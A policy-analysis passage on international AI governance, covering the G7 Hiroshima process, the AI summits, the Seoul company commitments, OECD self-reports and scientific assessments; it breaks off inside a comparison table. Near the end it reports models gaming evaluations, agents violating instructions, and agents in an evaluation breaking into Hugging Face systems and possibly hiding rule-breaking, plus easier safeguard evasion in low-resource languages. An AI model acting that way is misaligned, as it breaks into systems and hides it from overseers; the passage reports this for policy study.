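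Japan opened a more direct route in May 2024 with the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group. Fumio Kishida, then prime minister, announced the group of about 50 countries and regions on the sidelines of an OECD ministerial meeting. Digital Watch's *The Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group kicks off* describes it as a voluntary framework for countries that support the process. Members promise to work on implementing the G7's principles and code. This avoids the difficulty at Bletchley, because only governments willing to back a G7 text need to join. However, joining does not give them a vote on its contents.

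In February 2025 the group held its first meeting in person, in Tokyo, and added a Partners' Community for organisations. By that June the community had 24 members, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, the World Bank and the UN Development Programme, according to *Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group Meeting* (2025), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. A UN agency therefore helps to spread the G7's code, even though neither General Assembly resolution in the table mentions it.

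The group met in Tokyo again in March 2026 and issued an action plan for the year. Its members cited the discussions of G7 ministers and the New Delhi summit as their starting point, and described the work as voluntary (Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, 2026). *「広島AIプロセス・フレンズグループ アクションプラン2026」の概要* (2026), a summary by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, lists the plan's projects. The OECD is to run workshops on the reporting framework with Japan and Thailand, and Japan and Singapore are to study how well the framework fits with national rules. Participants across the projects include Anthropic, Google and a preparatory school.

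None of the projects in that summary is about security, but the study with Singapore could help with it a little. If a company's Hiroshima report also covers what Singapore's regulators ask about, officials in Tokyo and Singapore would read the same description of the company's safeguards. The company would have written that description itself, though, so allies would need their own tests before acting on it.

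### Paris, February 2025

France hosted the third summit, the AI Action Summit, on 10 and 11 February 2025. About 60 countries, including China and India, signed its main statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, but the United States and Britain refused. The Australian Government's *Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement* (2025) presents the text as building on the Bletchley and Seoul declarations, and the signatories also listed UN resolutions and the Hiroshima AI Process among the work they were continuing.

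The American reasons must be inferred from a speech and press reports. Vice President JD Vance warned the summit that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry". *JD Vance preaches innovation above all* (Nover, 2025) quotes him as saying he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety, "which was the title of the conference a couple of years ago". He also warned other countries against AI deals with authoritarian regimes. LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025) mentions reports that Washington disliked the wording on sustainable and inclusive AI.

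Britain gave almost the opposite explanation. According to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, a government spokesperson said that Britain agreed with much of the text, but that it lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not do enough to address "harder questions around national security". Downing Street denied following the United States, and Britain signed agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity at the same summit.

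Not everyone believed the government's explanation. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found it hard to tell what the government disagreed with in the statement. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact thought Britain was risking its credibility as a leader on safe AI. The trade body UKAI cautiously welcomed the refusal, partly because it left room to work closely with American partners.

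Britain's complaint about security had some merit, whatever its real motive. The Paris statement contained none of the risk thresholds that ministers at Seoul had planned to work on. That work was dropped when France, which had other priorities, became the host.

In *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*, Tasioulas, Cofone and Green welcomed the move away from the earlier summits' focus on AI safety, though their title suggests they were not satisfied with the outcome. Others had already criticised Seoul for diluting what made Bletchley unusual by adding other topics, and CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit* finds "some merit" in that criticism.

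### The G7 turns to adoption

The G7 also changed direction in 2025. At their June summit in Canada, the leaders issued a statement on "AI for prosperity" that mostly concerned getting people to use the technology. CADE's *G7 Leaders issue joint statement on AI for prosperity* (2025) describes plans to speed up the use of AI in public services, a roadmap to help small firms adopt it, and a work plan on AI and energy.

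The G7 leaders kept the Hiroshima AI Process but changed its purpose. By June 2025 they saw its Friends Group mainly as a way to help developing countries, and its reporting framework as one of several tools that could help businesses adopt AI and earn public confidence.

In Montreal in December 2025, the G7 industry and technology ministers presented a toolkit for small businesses as that year's follow-up to the Hiroshima process (G7, 2025). They also encouraged the OECD to explore guidance that would help people understand the reports companies had published. They wrote of "secure, responsible and trustworthy AI", where the G7 had earlier written "safe, secure and trustworthy".

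### New Delhi, February 2026

The fourth summit, in New Delhi, produced the series' most widely endorsed declaration. India delayed its release by a day to collect more signatures. *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (Embassy of India in Belgrade, 2026) lists 87 countries, the EU and a UN agency for agricultural development. Costa Rica and Guatemala joined soon afterwards, and *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (IANS, 2026) puts the total at 91. All seven G7 states signed, as did China, Russia and Iran.

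The United States signed a day after the head of its delegation, Michael Kratsios, told the summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI." It could do both because the text mostly takes note of platforms, playbooks and guiding principles that nobody has to use. The text uses the word "voluntary" ten times. It does not contain the words "safe" or "safety", and it mentions "existing international and other initiatives" without naming the G7, a UN resolution or any of the three earlier summits.

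The summits' language on AI risk softened between Bletchley and New Delhi. At Bletchley, governments warned of possible catastrophe and called it "especially urgent" to deepen their understanding of the risks of frontier AI. In New Delhi, they dropped the warning and wrote that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important".

The AI researcher Stuart Russell was less critical of the result, calling the commitments "not completely inconsequential" in eNCA's *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026) and urging countries to turn them into binding law. The declaration did bring back Washington and London, which had refused to sign in Paris, but with a text that Russia and Iran could also sign.

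### What replaced "safe"

The G7 digital ministers met in Paris on 29 May 2026 and again used the new phrase "secure, responsible and trustworthy AI" (G7, 2026). They welcomed the Friends Group's action plan and commended a revised version of the reporting framework. They did not mention the UN Scientific Panel, the Global Dialogue or any of the AI summits. Their declaration uses the word "safe" mostly in a chapter on protecting children online.

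The G7 and the summits have kept "trustworthy" and "secure" in their language since 2023 but replaced "safe" with "responsible" or "robust". The most likely cause is the change of government in the United States. G7 texts need every member's agreement, and after Vance's speech in Paris other governments knew that Washington disliked the word. The old phrase still appears where the United States has less control over the drafting. The General Assembly used "safe, secure and trustworthy" in August 2025, as did the Friends Group, which Japan leads, in March 2026.

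The change of word matters less than it might seem for some of the dangers that concern allies. The ministers wrote in May 2026 that malicious actors may misuse AI for cyberattacks and to develop "chemical, biological, and radiological capabilities". The Bletchley Declaration is less specific and mentions only cybersecurity and biotechnology. An official who wants the G7 to work on AI-assisted weapons can cite the newer text.

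Governments raised loss of control at both Bletchley and Seoul, but the G7 ministers do not list it among the sources of AI risk in their May 2026 declaration. They name design flaws, cybersecurity vulnerabilities and misuse. A model that escapes human oversight might count as a design flaw, but the ministers do not say so. Allies who want to coordinate on that danger have to rely on the texts of 2023 and 2024, when the United States had a different government.

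The ministers did create one new link between forums. They said they would start discussions on making different methods of AI risk assessment easier to compare, and would involve the OECD and members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. This is the current name of the network of institutes that grew out of the Seoul summit. The plan comes close to one forum giving work to a body that grew out of another, although the ministers promised only discussions and set no deadline.

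### Proposals to reform the summit series

People who study the summits have long worried about dropped tasks. Before the Paris summit, *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, called for a regular schedule, a focused agenda and a more open way of choosing hosts. GovAI argued that early momentum alone would not keep the series going. In *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) credited the series with achievements including the Bletchley Declaration and the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, but thought its organisers had to stop improvising.

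In July 2026, a partly overlapping group at the Oxford Martin School, a research institute at Oxford University, revisited the summits in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*. Velasco, Schuler and colleagues (2026) found that the summits had grown in size and participation, with hosts announced through 2028. But the series still relied on informal structures, an agenda set by each host and an ad hoc secretariat, and they concluded that this limits its long-term effect on policy. They again called for two tracks of participation, a more durable secretariat, coordinated agenda-setting, and technical meetings to complement the summits. They worry that larger public events could crowd out sustained work on frontier AI.

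A lasting secretariat would address the failure over thresholds most directly, because its staff would have had the job of reminding France what ministers had planned in Seoul. Outsiders are now trying to fill the gap. In *Building momentum from Delhi to Geneva* (2026), the non-profit Partnership on AI promises to track what governments and companies committed to at past summits, and to advise the Swiss hosts of the 2027 summit. Although it can publish a list of broken promises, it has no power to put an item on a government's agenda.

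A secretariat would be difficult to set up because governments would have to fund it and give it a mandate. The Trump administration rejects global governance of AI outright, so it seems unlikely to support a permanent body, even a small one with no power over anyone.

Two tracks would let a large public gathering continue while a smaller group of governments worked on frontier models. The two days at Bletchley were split in much the same way. Deciding who belongs in the smaller group is hard. GovAI thought the series depended on senior engagement from both the United States and China, which no other AI forum had secured from its start. Allies will be reluctant to discuss test results on the frontier track if China joins it. Without China, the track becomes roughly the group that signed the Seoul Declaration and loses much of what sets the summits apart from the G7.

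Technical meetings look like the easiest of the four changes. They need no new institution, and specialists could keep working on a question such as thresholds while the host and political theme change. Washington has also shown it will accept this kind of work by agreeing in May 2026 to the G7 ministers' plan to compare risk assessment methods.

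## Rules for AI companies: the Hiroshima code and the Seoul commitments

Private companies build nearly all frontier models, so allied governments depend on them to notice dangerous capabilities, protect models from theft and report when something goes wrong. The forums have produced two sets of voluntary rules for these companies: the Hiroshima code of conduct, which the G7 published in October 2023, and the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies agreed to at the Seoul summit in May 2024.

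Several of the largest developers, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, take part in both schemes. The Hiroshima code is a broad list of good practices, while the Seoul commitments concentrate on severe risks. Companies that sign the Seoul commitments promise to say in advance what would make them stop developing or deploying a model.

### What the G7 asks of companies

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* contains 11 actions, which fall into five rough groups:

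- **Finding and reducing risks:** test systems before release and throughout their life (action 1), watch for weaknesses and misuse after release (2), and invest in safety research (8).
- **Informing others:** publish what a system can and cannot do (3), share information about incidents and risks (4), and disclose policies for managing risk (5).
- **Security:** protect models, servers and data from theft (6).
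- **Content and data:** mark AI-generated material, for example with watermarks (7), and protect personal data and intellectual property (11).
- **Wider benefits:** work on problems such as climate change and health (9), and help to develop technical standards (10).

Actions 1, 4 and 6 matter most for national security. Under action 1, companies should use internal and independent testers to check whether AI could help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, because it can "lower barriers to entry, including for non-state actors". The testers should also look for other dangers, including offensive cyber capabilities and models that copy themselves. G7 ministers left loss of control out of their list of AI risks in May 2026, but companies that follow the code should still test for self-copying.

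Action 6 covers the theft of model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who steals them can run the model without its developer's safeguards. The G7 wants companies to keep weights in "an appropriately secure environment with limited access" and to run a programme for detecting insider threats. It does not specify how good the security should be, so a company could follow action 6 and still be unable to keep out a foreign intelligence service.

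Under action 4, companies should give other developers and, "as appropriate", public authorities their evaluation reports and information on security risks, "dangerous intended or unintended capabilities" and attempts to get around safeguards. The G7 set no deadline, did not define an incident and did not specify which government a company should tell first.

The G7 presented the code as guidance for use "while governments develop more enduring and/or detailed governance and regulatory approaches". It also said that companies should not build or release systems that facilitate terrorism or pose substantial risks to security, but did not explain how a company would know whether a risk was substantial. The Seoul commitments go further on that point.

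### What companies promised in Seoul

Nine of the first 16 signatories were American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, IBM, xAI and Inflection AI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu AI from China. Two more American companies, Nvidia and Magic, and two more Chinese ones, MiniMax and 01.AI, joined in February 2025, as MLex (2025) reported. Fifteen of the 20 therefore have their headquarters in the United States or in a country with a US defence treaty.

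The full text is available in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), part of an online archive of AI laws and policies. Each company promised to take these steps:

1. Assess the risks of its frontier models before releasing them and, as appropriate, before and during training.
2. Set thresholds at which a severe risk would be "deemed intolerable" unless the company reduced it.
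3. Explain how it will keep risks below those thresholds, including by securing unreleased model weights.
4. Set out what it will do if a model reaches a threshold. If nothing can bring the risk down far enough, it will "not develop or deploy a model or system at all".
5. Publish all this in a safety framework before the Paris summit of February 2025.

For example, a company might decide that it would be intolerable for a model to substantially help someone with basic biology training make a dangerous virus. If tests suggest that a new model can do this, the company adds safeguards, such as filters that block certain questions, and assesses the remaining risk. The company has promised not to release the model if that risk is still above the threshold.

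Each company chooses its own thresholds, because governments never agreed on shared ones. Companies did promise to take input from "trusted actors", including their home governments "as appropriate", and to give these actors details too sensitive to publish. A company's home government is that of the country where it has its headquarters, such as the United States for OpenAI and China for Zhipu. A company may also treat an allied government as a trusted actor, but has not promised to.

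The signatories' approach to any of the commitments "may evolve in the future", provided that they explain the change in public.

According to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), the commitments build on the Hiroshima code, among other texts. Eight of the code's 11 actions correspond closely to the eight existing practices that the signatories affirmed, such as outside testing, insider-threat safeguards and marking AI-generated content. The main additions to the code are the thresholds and the promise to stop.

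### How the Hiroshima reporting framework works

The G7 leaders promised in the code to develop ways of monitoring it. In March 2024, under Italy's presidency, G7 ministers asked the OECD for help. The OECD drafted a questionnaire, which 20 organisations in ten countries tested that summer, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process*. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* says the finished version opened on 7 February 2025.

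An organisation can take part if it is based in an OECD country, a member country of the Global Partnership on AI, or a country that has accepted the OECD's AI recommendation. The original questionnaire had 39 questions in seven sections, from risk evaluation and information security to research and public benefit. The organisation answers them all and attests that the answers are true to the best of its knowledge.

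The OECD then checks that the organisation is eligible, has answered every question and has provided working links, as described in its *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. It does not assess whether the answers are accurate or whether the practices are good. It publishes the report in full and expects a new one every year. It may delist an organisation that reports late, gives false information or acts against its own report, but it has no routine inspection that would uncover false information or breaches of the report.

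By the end of 2025 the OECD had published 25 reports, from organisations as different as Microsoft, a telecoms operator that serves one country, and a preparatory school in South Korea. It analysed the first 20 in *How are AI developers managing risks?* and summarised the results in *G7 AI transparency reporting*. The OECD found that larger technology firms paid more attention to society-wide risks and had more advanced evaluation methods. Developers of highly capable models had set thresholds that triggered extra safeguards. Watermarks and similar tools were still rare. Participants strongly opposed ranking the reports, arguing that it would punish honesty and discourage others from taking part.

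*The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) is a more critical independent assessment. It draws on 24 reports of between nine and 60 pages, a survey of 110 people who work on AI, and interviews. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten mixed these with details of specific models and one concentrated on models, so the reports were hard to compare. Most organisations did not clearly separate current practices from planned ones. They described their safety tests but rarely gave results, such as error rates.

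Bogen and colleagues also noticed that some developers of foundation models, the general-purpose systems on which other products run, gave less detail than smaller firms, even though they had more staff to write the answers. Some mostly linked to material on their own websites. The lack of detail was partly due to the questions, many of which covered whether an organisation did something but not how.

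### Version 2.0 and the 2026 round

The OECD launched a revised questionnaire in Paris on 28 May 2026. According to the OECD (2026), the new version is simpler and more structured, covers AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision), and has different questions for model developers, application developers and users of AI. More than 50 organisations pledged to complete it. The OECD asked for reports by 1 September for its next analysis.

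The OECD published 31 reports on 2 October 2026 and four more in November. The total of 35 is up from 25 in the first round, and at least 15 of the first-round organisations reported again. The reports include new ones from Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, and Cohere's first.

Most of the growth came from France, which held the G7 presidency and went from no reports to ten. No organisation listed under Britain or Italy reported in either round, though both belong to the G7. By the end of November, fewer than half of the organisations that had pledged in May had a new report on the OECD's list. Amazon and Mistral were among those without one. Amazon's only report dates from October 2025, so its next one is overdue under the yearly rule.

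The new reports also seem less concerned with frontier AI. Many of the newcomers, such as the Paris transport operator RATP, use AI or build applications with it. That suits the G7's turn towards adoption, but only a handful of the 35 reports are relevant to a security official interested in frontier models.

Self-reporting is useful for some purposes. It puts a company's account of its practices on the public record, where journalists, customers and employees can compare it with what the company does. Readers may learn, for example, whether a company has an insider-threat programme. Several participants also told the OECD that writing the report had improved communication between their technical, legal and executive staff.

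A report cannot establish whether the programme would catch a spy, because the OECD does not verify the answers and tells organisations to leave out confidential or otherwise sensitive information. An ally deciding whether to trust a developer with secrets would want to know, for example, how well the company had resisted attempted break-ins, which the company has good reasons not to publish. Allies would need a confidential channel, or tests by their own institutes, to find out.

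### One company under both schemes

Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, illustrates how the two schemes fit together. In April 2025 it filed its first Hiroshima report, the *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), in which it answered most questions by directing readers to the Transparency Hub on its website. The question on information security had five parts, covering subjects such as access to model weights and insider threats. Anthropic answered all five with one sentence pointing to two sections of the hub.

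It answered a few questions directly. It uses incident reports to identify risks, and it trains all new staff on its Responsible Scaling Policy. It also belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members have agreed to share information about threats and dangerous capabilities. The forum announced in February 2026 that members had shared such information, but did not say which firms had done so or what the information concerned.

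The Responsible Scaling Policy is also the safety framework that Anthropic promised under the Seoul commitments, so one document covers much of what is expected of the company under both schemes. The table compares the two sets of expectations, using the original Hiroshima questionnaire.

| Subject | Hiroshima report | Seoul commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | How the company tests models and whether outsiders help | Risk assessments, checked against thresholds |
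| Intolerable risk | How it defines "unreasonable risks" | Specific thresholds, with reasons and examples |
| Risks it cannot reduce | Not asked | A process for stopping, and a promise to use it |
| Model weights | Access limits and insider-threat detection | Security controls for unreleased weights |
| Incidents | How it shares information with others | A promise to "work toward information sharing" |
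| Copyright and personal data | Asked | Not asked |
| Military use of its models | Not asked | Not asked |
| Warnings to allied governments | Not asked | Not asked |

The two schemes duplicate each other on testing, model weights and incidents. Anthropic sensibly handles this by keeping one set of pages up to date and linking to it. But as Bogen and colleagues point out about links in general, a company can change or delete a web page, which makes it harder to track what it promised in a given year.

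The last two rows matter most to allies. A company could answer every Hiroshima question and keep every Seoul promise without telling Japan or Britain that its model had helped someone attack their power grids. Neither scheme sets a deadline for reporting incidents or requires an independent audit.

### Whether companies kept the Seoul promises

The promise to publish a safety framework is the easiest to check. By December 2025, ten months after the deadline, 12 of the 20 signatories had done so, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The 12 were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI.

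METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories as having published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM summarised its existing governance practices and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices, but neither document is quite what the companies promised.

The Seoul summit was only partly responsible for the 12 frameworks. Companies began to publish such policies in September 2023, and OpenAI adopted its own that year. The summit probably had more influence on companies that had no policy at the time, though some might have written one anyway as regulation approached.

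The quality of the frameworks is harder to judge. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, asks a panel of experts to grade leading AI companies about twice a year. In the December edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2025), reviewers found a persistent gap between what companies published and what they did. Companies lacked independent oversight, measurable thresholds and clear triggers for action.

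The next edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), came out in July and uses evidence up to 3 June 2026. The table combines its grades for safety frameworks with its record of which companies take part in each scheme. Z.ai is Zhipu's current name.

| Company | Hiroshima report | Seoul commitments | Framework published | Grade for framework | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
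| Anthropic | Yes | Signed | Yes | B- | Signed |
| OpenAI | Yes | Signed | Yes | C+ | Signed |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Signed | Yes | C | Signed |
| Meta | No | Signed | Yes | C- | Declined |
| xAI | No | Signed | Yes | D | Signed one chapter |
| Z.ai | No | Signed | No | D- | No public position |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | Not signed | No | D- | No public position |
| Mistral | No | Signed | No | F | Signed |
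| DeepSeek | No | Not signed | No | F | No public position |

The three companies that had filed Hiroshima reports also have the best grades. Companies that already manage risk well have more to report and less reason to avoid reporting it, so this does not prove that filing made them safer.

These grades call for some caution. They average the opinions of expert reviewers, who could each decide how much weight to give each piece of evidence, and the institute relied on public documents and company surveys that it could not verify. But the specific criticisms are easy to check against the frameworks. For example, reviewers wanted Anthropic to replace descriptive thresholds with numerical ones, and OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to overrule its internal safety group.

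The most serious finding, from the Future of Life Institute, is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or withdrawn pledges to pause on their own if a model came close to a danger threshold. Some had made a pause depend on what their competitors did.

The companies' argument has some merit. If a careful company stops while a careless one carries on, the world gets the dangerous model anyway, and the careful company loses its influence over how people build it. But the signatories in Seoul made no exception for what competitors do. A company that adds one changes the central promise, although the clause about evolving approaches arguably allows this if the company explains why.

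A pledge that depends on competitors is much less useful to allied governments than the original one. To predict whether a company would hold back a dangerous model, they would need to know how it judges its rivals, including Chinese ones.

### Where the law has taken over

Governments have now turned some of these promises into legal duties. The most developed example is the European Union's AI Act, which has applied to providers of general-purpose models since August 2025. The OECD's *EU General-Purpose AI (GPAI) Code of Practice* (2026) describes how the EU's code translates the act's duties into specific measures on testing, incident reports and governance. Signing the code is voluntary, but the act's duties bind companies either way. Meta, which declined to sign, must show that it complies by other means.

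California's frontier AI law, SB 53, takes over the main Seoul promise by requiring large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework and follow it. Like the EU code and New York's RAISE Act, it also replaces the vague wording on incidents with deadlines. The Future of Life Institute sets them out:

- **EU code of practice:** a first report within two to 15 days, depending on how serious the incident is, then updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.
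- **California:** a report within 15 days of discovering a critical safety incident.
- **New York:** a report within 72 hours.

Both state laws shorten the deadline to 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

These rules make a difference for some companies. OpenAI told the institute that it had no written policy requiring it to notify any outside body of an incident, but California law requires it to report critical ones. Anthropic published a compliance framework in February 2026 that describes how it will detect and report incidents under the Californian and European rules.

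Legislators in California and New York had public safety in mind more than espionage. Their laws count the theft of model weights as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied a model and used it quietly, these provisions would not oblige the developer to report the theft. Allies would probably want to hear about such a theft sooner than about most other incidents, but the voluntary rules don't guarantee a report either.

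The reports also go to the authorities that passed the laws. A warning sent to officials in Sacramento or Brussels does not automatically reach Tokyo, and governments would need separate arrangements to pass it on.

### Do voluntary rules change anything?

A critic could find this record bleak. Companies write their own thresholds, report on themselves and relax their promises when competition gets harder. Eight of the 20 Seoul signatories missed the deadline by at least ten months without penalty. DeepSeek and Alibaba never signed, and a hostile government or criminal group can use whichever model has the weakest safeguards.

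Supporters did not expect the commitments to be enough by themselves. When the UK government announced them, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio welcomed them but said other regulatory measures would "obviously" have to accompany them. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, thought they would help lay the foundation for domestic regulation. Ben Garfinkel, the director of GovAI, expected them to help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough.

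All three predictions have held up fairly well. California now requires the kind of document that companies first published voluntarily, and legislators could see from existing frameworks that the requirement was practical. Legislation has also influenced voluntary reporting. Hersey (2025) notes in *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?* that companies emphasised EU legislation in their Hiroshima reports as a source of their approach to governance. Outsiders could catch companies weakening their promises to pause only because the companies had published those promises.

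There is also some evidence of restraint. In 2026 Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model, which could find and exploit unknown software flaws without human guidance. The Seoul commitments call for roughly this response when a model crosses a risk threshold. Anthropic might have done the same without them, since a wave of cyberattacks using its model would have been disastrous for the company.

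The reply is weakest for companies that care little about their reputation for safety. Governments could give these companies a commercial reason to take part. Bogen and colleagues suggest that governments in the Hiroshima Friends Group treat a good report as an advantage when they decide what to buy or fund. Allied defence ministries could go further and refuse to buy from any frontier developer that has not published thresholds or will not promise to tell them promptly if its model weights are stolen. They could do this through their own contracts, without a new treaty or the agreement of every G7 member.

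## Scientific assessment: the International AI Safety Report and the UN panel

AI companies choose what to say about themselves in safety frameworks and Hiroshima reports. Governments that want a more independent view can turn to a scientific assessment, in which experts review the existing research and explain what it shows and where it is weak, without recommending policy.

Governments also use model tests and intelligence assessments, which differ from scientific assessments. In a model test, people give a particular AI model a set of tasks to find out what it can do. In an intelligence assessment, a government's analysts use secret sources to judge what an adversary can do and intends to do. On biological weapons, for example, testers might find that a new model can correct mistakes in a laboratory procedure, and intelligence analysts might learn that a terrorist group is trying to rent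 a laboratory. A scientific assessment would use the published studies to estimate how much AI models help people with no training.

Two regular scientific assessments of AI now exist: the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of the Bletchley summit, and the work of the UN Scientific Panel. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the report and co-chairs the panel.

### The International AI Safety Report

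The governments at Bletchley asked for shared evidence on general-purpose AI to inform their decisions. The first edition of the International AI Safety Report came out in January 2025 and the second, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in February 2026.

More than 30 writers, most of them at universities and research institutes, drafted the second edition and had full control of its contents. AI companies, civil society groups and outside specialists commented on drafts, as did an Expert Advisory Panel nominated by governments and international organisations. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models, ran the secretariat with Mila, a Quebec research institute founded by Bengio.

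The list of nominators includes 29 states, among them China, as well as the EU, the OECD and the UN. The United States is the only original signatory of the Bletchley Declaration that is not on it. The report does not seem to have lost much American expertise as a result, since researchers at Harvard, Stanford and MIT helped to write it, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI reviewed it.

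The first edition also covered bias, environmental damage, privacy and copyright. The second edition concentrates on "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. This narrower focus is partly meant to complement the new UN panel.

### What the 2026 edition found on security

In 2025 several companies released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. In one study, OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology procedures.

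A novice would still need equipment, restricted materials and practical skill, but Bengio and colleagues were unsure how much these barriers still matter. This is hard to test because asking volunteers to make a real pathogen could violate the Biological Weapons Convention. Researchers instead use harmless substitute tasks, such as growing low-risk bacteria. Early studies found that AI gave little or no advantage over an internet search, while a more recent one found a substantial advantage.

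Specialised AI tools for biology have fewer protections than the big general-purpose models. One survey of 375 such tools found safeguards in only 3%.

Bengio and colleagues concluded that existing systems lacked the abilities to escape human control permanently. They also found that models had become more likely to recognise a test and to exploit loopholes in it, so testers could miss a dangerous ability. This may be the most useful finding for allies who plan to rely on each other's tests.

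### How the UN chose its 40 experts

Under resolution 79/325, the UN Scientific Panel reviews research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, and presents an annual report to the Global Dialogue. It can also issue thematic briefs on subjects of its choice and update the General Assembly up to twice a year. Its work must be relevant to policy but not prescribe it, and military AI is outside its remit.

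More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries answered an open call for panel members in autumn 2025, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. The Secretary-General recommended 40 of them for three-year terms, taking account of expertise, region, gender and governments' nominations. No country may have more than two members. China, Germany and the United States have two each, and every other G7 country has one. Members serve in a personal capacity, disclose interests that might conflict with the work and promise not to take instructions from any government.

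The Assembly had created the panel without a vote. But in February 2026 the United States asked for a recorded vote on the appointments and objected to the panel as an overreach, as UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* reports. The Assembly approved the 40 members by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, according to the United Nations. WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) notes that American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China.

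Allies evidently did not share Washington's objection. The panel's three government donors, Germany, Japan and Spain, all have defence treaties with the United States.

Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that bodies like the UN panel lose authority unless they balance political legitimacy with scientific credibility. Choosing members from every region helps with legitimacy, but the panel's credibility will depend on what it publishes.

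### The preliminary report of July 2026

The panel first met on 3 March 2026 and elected two co-chairs, Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, who won the Nobel Peace Prize. Its members wrote their preliminary report in about a month and a half, and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published it on 1 July. It covers seven domains:

- the science of AI and where it is heading
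- uses in science, health, education and agriculture
- the economy
- security, systems and the environment
- human rights, information and democracy
- culture, personal autonomy and child safety
- management, governance and reliability

The panel's central finding is that AI is improving faster than people can measure or govern it. Companies design most of the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mainly see the results that companies choose to share. Most governments, including many in rich countries, lack the staff to assess a frontier model. The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China has 15%.

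The panel also found no reliable way to keep control of highly autonomous AI systems, and it found growing evidence that AI agents sometimes violate their instructions. Policymakers face an "evidence dilemma" because if they wait for clear evidence, it may be too late to act.

The members aimed for broad agreement, so their findings are cautious. At the launch, Ressa called the report "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because the most contested claims had needed the most evidence and negotiation. A reporter asked whether a panel that refuses to recommend anything would end up like the IPCC, the UN's climate panel, whose early descriptions of the science had not led governments to act. According to a UN transcript, Bengio answered that mixing facts with preferences distorts the facts, and mentioned the political wrangling over the IPCC's summaries.

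The panel found that AI is lowering the expertise an attacker needs for biological and chemical weapons, but it listed the size of the risk among its evidence gaps. It also excluded misuse in the military domain, so a planner worried about a hostile state's weapons programme will find little in the report.

The panel also repeats the figure of 118 countries "not engaged in major AI governance discussions" without mentioning that the count covers only seven initiatives.

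### The thematic briefs

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first brief on 21 September and summarised it in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The brief concerns AI agents that, while OpenAI was evaluating them that summer, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

The panel offered two readings of the incident. The simpler is that people had neglected basic cybersecurity. The more serious is that the way companies now train agents can give them goals that nobody intended, and that such agents may deliberately break safety rules and hide what they have done. People stopped the agents in this case, but the panel did not take this as proof that people could stop more capable ones. It suggested that keeping AI safe may no longer depend only on how companies govern themselves, and may now also concern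 countries' shared security.

This appears to reverse the International AI Safety Report's view in February that existing systems could not cause a loss of control, but the two texts differ partly because they define the term differently. In the report, it means that a system operates outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. The UN panel uses it to mean that people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. An incident that people eventually stopped could therefore meet the panel's definition but not the report's. Allied officials who quote either text should check which definition they are using.

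A second brief, on helping countries acquire AI skills and institutions, followed in November. The stated main message of UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* is that countries can benefit from AI without building frontier models. The brief also notes that people can get around a model's safeguards more easily in some languages with little training data. An institute that tests a model only in English could miss this.

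The panel's next annual report is due in time for the second Global Dialogue in May 2027, according to Mila.

### How the two assessments compare

| | International AI Safety Report | UN Scientific Panel |
|---|---|---|
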